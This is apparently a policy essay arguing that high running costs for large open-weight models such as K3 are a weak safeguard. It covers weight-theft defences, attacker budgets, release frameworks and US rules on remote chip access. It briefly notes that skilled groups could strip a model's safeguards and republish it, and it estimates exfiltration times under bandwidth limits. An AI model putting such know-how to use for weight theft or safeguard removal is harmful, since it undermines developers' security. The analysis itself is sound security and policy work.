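In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, responds to people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from the most skilled state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts most of their evidence, including that attackers need to succeed only once and that the operation that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment reportedly cost around a billion dollars. But he argues that almost nobody needs to copy a model's weights, since customers and even most researchers only need its answers. A data centre could therefore strictly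 limit what passes through its cables, so that text can leave but the weights can't.

To slow a thief much, a limit on outgoing data would have to apply to each server separately. A token is about four characters, so a server that writes 1,200 tokens a second sends out about 5 kilobytes a second. A thief limited to that rate would need ten years to copy K3's 1.56 terabytes. If the limit were instead set at the total output of a data centre with a thousand such servers, the copy would take less than four days.

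Brundage doesn't want this for every model, because security is expensive. A company whose competitors are only months behind couldn't accept a measure that halved the speed of its research. He would protect the weights of the most capable models, give up on keeping most research ideas secret, and have governments help pay for the necessary technology. His argument gives developers a reason to ask whether they could get by with less security for a model that is expensive to run.

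### Which attackers could pay anyway

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can put into one operation, and defines a matching security level for each. The table compares each category's maximum budget with the cost of renting one eight-chip K3 server, about $66 an hour.

| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Server time for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 15 hours |
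| Professional working alone | $10,000 | 6 days |
| Crime syndicate or malicious insider | $1 million | 21 months |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | $10 million | 17 years |
| Leading state agency, top priority | $1 billion | 1,700 years |

Running costs are a serious problem only for the first two categories of attackers, and fairly basic security already stops most of them. If a developer settled for the second level of security instead of the third because its model was expensive to run, it would be exposed to crime syndicates, which can spend as much on one break-in as it costs to run K3 for 21 months. A syndicate could also sell or leak copies of the model, which might benefit poor attackers too.

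The case for relying on cost is stronger at the bottom of the table, where extra security is also most expensive. China's shortage of chips would limit its use of a stolen model, so Ord's claim that inference scaling "somewhat" lowers the value of securing weights seems right here. But the theft would still be intolerable, because a state would save the whole cost of training and could easily afford the 130 servers needed to read the messages of ten million people.

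Running costs are more useful for deciding which models to guard first. Companies often offer a large model and a smaller one that does nearly as well. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash comes fairly close to K3 with a file about a ninth of the size. If a private developer's models were similar, a thief with little money would be better off with the smaller one, and could also copy it faster. A developer that spent its whole security budget on the largest model might leave the model more useful to such a thief unprotected.

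A developer also needs to know what its model can do when someone spends heavily on running it. *The Inference Gap* points out that companies usually test models at a fixed inference budget before release, so they miss abilities that appear only when the same weights get more computation. It recommends tests that take the budget into account. If the likely thief is a syndicate with a million dollars, a test that spends $100 per task gives little indication of what the syndicate could do.

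### Does a large model's size make it safer to release?

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, come close to counting running costs as a safeguard. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They write that people need substantial computing power and skill to run the largest open-weight models or train them further, so the risk of misuse is "concentrated among well-resourced actors".

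But Tse and colleagues don't use this claim when they explain how to set thresholds for release. They ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Possible misusers range from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with as many resources as a developer. An open release reaches all of them, and the developer can't choose among them. They therefore conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a private one. They also want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced user could do with it after fine-tuning.

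Their caution is sensible, because K3 has already weakened the claim about cost. One of their categories is the skilled developer with a single server, which is enough to run K3. Fine-tuning such a large model takes more equipment, but only one team has to do it. Tse and colleagues note that a professional group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users would still have to rent a server or find someone to host the altered model, so cost would slow them down a little.

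Official reports have mostly focused on issues other than running costs. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence that they added enough risk to justify restrictions, given what people could already do with private models and the internet, and it asked the government to keep watching for such evidence. The largest open-weight model at the time, Meta's Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and could run on one eight-chip server. K3 has seven times as many parameters and also runs on one server, with newer and more expensive chips.

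The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by Tse and colleagues, finds that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. This build-up is a reason against relying on running costs for protection. Each new open model may look too expensive to be dangerous when it is released, while earlier models get cheaper to run or are replaced by small models that perform as well.

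Developers' own safety frameworks generally base precautions on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's, for example, has recommended one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous ability. But Meta's February 2025 framework also let the company consider an attacker's expenses and access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories when judging how much a model would help. That is reasonable as long as the company compares the expense with a real budget for a particular harm. An assessment that treated K3 as out of reach because a server costs half a million dollars would overlook anyone who can rent one for a weekend.

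### The industry's case for open release

More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. It appeared while officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese models after K3's debut. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

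The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models to find weaknesses and prepare for attacks. They add that intruders can breach private models too, and that relying on a few of them leaves everyone exposed if one fails.

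They never offer running costs as a safeguard. They praise open weights for lowering costs and ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. If they succeed, any protection that high costs provide will shrink. A government can't promote cheap AI as an economic benefit and also rely on high costs for security, at least for the same models.

Dario Amodei replied on behalf of Anthropic three days later. He opposes a ban on open-weight models because the people he worries about are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or private. He also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while building a defence would take years.

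Amodei relies on scarce computing power as a defence against governments. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, mainly so that Chinese developers can't train models more powerful than American ones. Restricting sales is different from relying on market prices to limit access, because a government decides who may buy the chips and can change that decision.

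### Why a high price is not a control

High running costs keep out people who can't afford them, whatever those people intend to do. A ransomware gang can pay to run a model, for example, while the hospital it attacks may not be able to. Someone who controls access to the model can instead choose whom to admit, refuse a particular request and shut out a user who turns out to be dangerous.

No one can restore a cost barrier after prices fall. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten its checks in response to new dangers, but the developer of an open-weight model can no longer control access to it after uploading the file.

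A safer rule is to ask whether the release would still be acceptable if the model cost nothing to run. A developer might make an exception when the delay itself would be useful, for example when software makers need a year to fix the flaws the model could find. The developer would then need some reason to believe that the delay will last a year and that someone will fix the flaws.

### Making computing harder for some people to get

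Governments can make running costs work more like a control by raising them for particular buyers. Prices for smuggled chips show that they have some power to do this. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November, as NVIDIA imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners.

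The most important recent measure is a US rule that took effect on November 19. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, says the rule is meant to close that route (BIS, 2026).

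The rule works through chip sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose parent is headquartered there. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

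"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 15,800, so we can translate the threshold into copies of K3:

> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
>
> 760 ÷ 20 H100s per K3 server ≈ 38 servers

Renting 38 servers, enough to run roughly 900 copies of K3 at once, would cost about $22 million a year. The rule is therefore aimed at projects large enough to run a workforce of AIs. A Chinese company could rent a few dozen K3 servers in one data centre without reaching the threshold, and more in another if the two aren't linked. The rule also doesn't apply to a criminal gang that rents through a front company in Europe.

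Chips already in China are outside its reach, as are chips that China makes. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that Alibaba's cloud division said its own chips were compatible with K3 within about a day of the weights' release, and that a system with Huawei chips had also been adapted to run K3.

The same rule removed the export category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, but officials announced in May that they would not enforce it. The United States has thus shifted from controlling weights towards controlling chips, which makes each developer's own security more important.

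### Checks by cloud and hosting companies

Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. The US government already requires this in some cases. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies that apply for certain chip export licences to show that the buyer will screen remote users rigorously. They must also list any remote users from eight countries, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

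An identity check would help most against someone who needs many servers for months, because that person has to pay large bills under some name. It helps less against someone who rents one server for a weekend, since thousands of ordinary businesses do the same. It doesn't help when an intruder uses a stolen account, because the account's real owner has already passed the check.

Hosting companies know more about how a model is used than cloud companies do, because they run the model and can see people's requests. They could monitor those requests and close accounts, much as a private developer does. Tse and colleagues expect hosting and distribution platforms to take on this work, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot do it.

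Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* instead proposes that the US government test Chinese models and publish standards for trustworthy ones, aimed mainly at cloud providers and software companies. The government could then use the test results to bar American companies from hosting particular models. The proposal is mostly meant to protect a model's users from security flaws and political bias, so it would need further rules to stop users from harming other people.

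Developers could impose some duties on hosts through their licences. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a hosting business with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to make a separate agreement with the company. Moonshot could in principle use these agreements to require hosts to check their customers. But smaller hosts would be exempt, and criminal ones would ignore the licence.

| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
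|---|---|---|
| Licences for remote chip access | Large rentals by companies from China and other embargoed countries | Rentals below the threshold, chips already in those countries, Chinese chips, and customers from everywhere else |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | People who rent chips in their own name | Stolen accounts, front companies and privately owned hardware |
| Monitoring by hosting companies | People who use a model on a law-abiding service | Private copies, and hosts in countries that don't enforce the rules |

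None of these measures stops someone from running a small model on a laptop, or from running K3 itself very slowly on a home-built machine. They work best against harms that need a lot of computing. If someone wants a few million tokens of advice, only monitoring by the host applies, and a person with a private server can avoid that too.

### Burdens on lawful users, defenders and poorer countries

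Nearly everyone who rents AI chips has a lawful purpose, so almost all the burden of checking customers falls on innocent people. A threshold of 38 servers applies to few customers, but it misses nearly every criminal and terrorist. Lowering it to one server would catch more of them, but would also cover every startup and university department that runs a large open-weight model. Morrison Foerster expects major effects on a broad set of industries even at the current threshold, and advises companies with several data centres to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers.

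Monitoring has another drawback, because many organisations choose open-weight models to keep their data private. A hospital that wants a model to read patients' records may not want a hosting company to see them. It could run the model on its own server, but it would have to pay for that server.

The US rule also sorts customers by nationality, which is a poor guide to their intentions. A Chinese company that wants to translate novels faces the same threshold as one that works for the army. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States can qualify for an exemption, so a Brazilian university may need a licence for chips that an American company could install in the same city without one.

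This adds to a shortage the market had already created, since most countries had no public cloud with AI chips to rent. Tse and colleagues count wider access among the main benefits of open weights, because people can adapt a model to languages and local needs that large companies neglect. High running costs remove much of that benefit for the largest models.

Defenders with little money have the same problem, and governments could help them without making computing cheaper for everyone. They could pay for computing time for hospitals, software maintainers and laboratories that pass a check, and developers could give those groups early access to models. Z.AI did something similar in August, when it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it offered wider access and then published the weights. Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and small organisations outside the United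 States and China may find it hardest to qualify.
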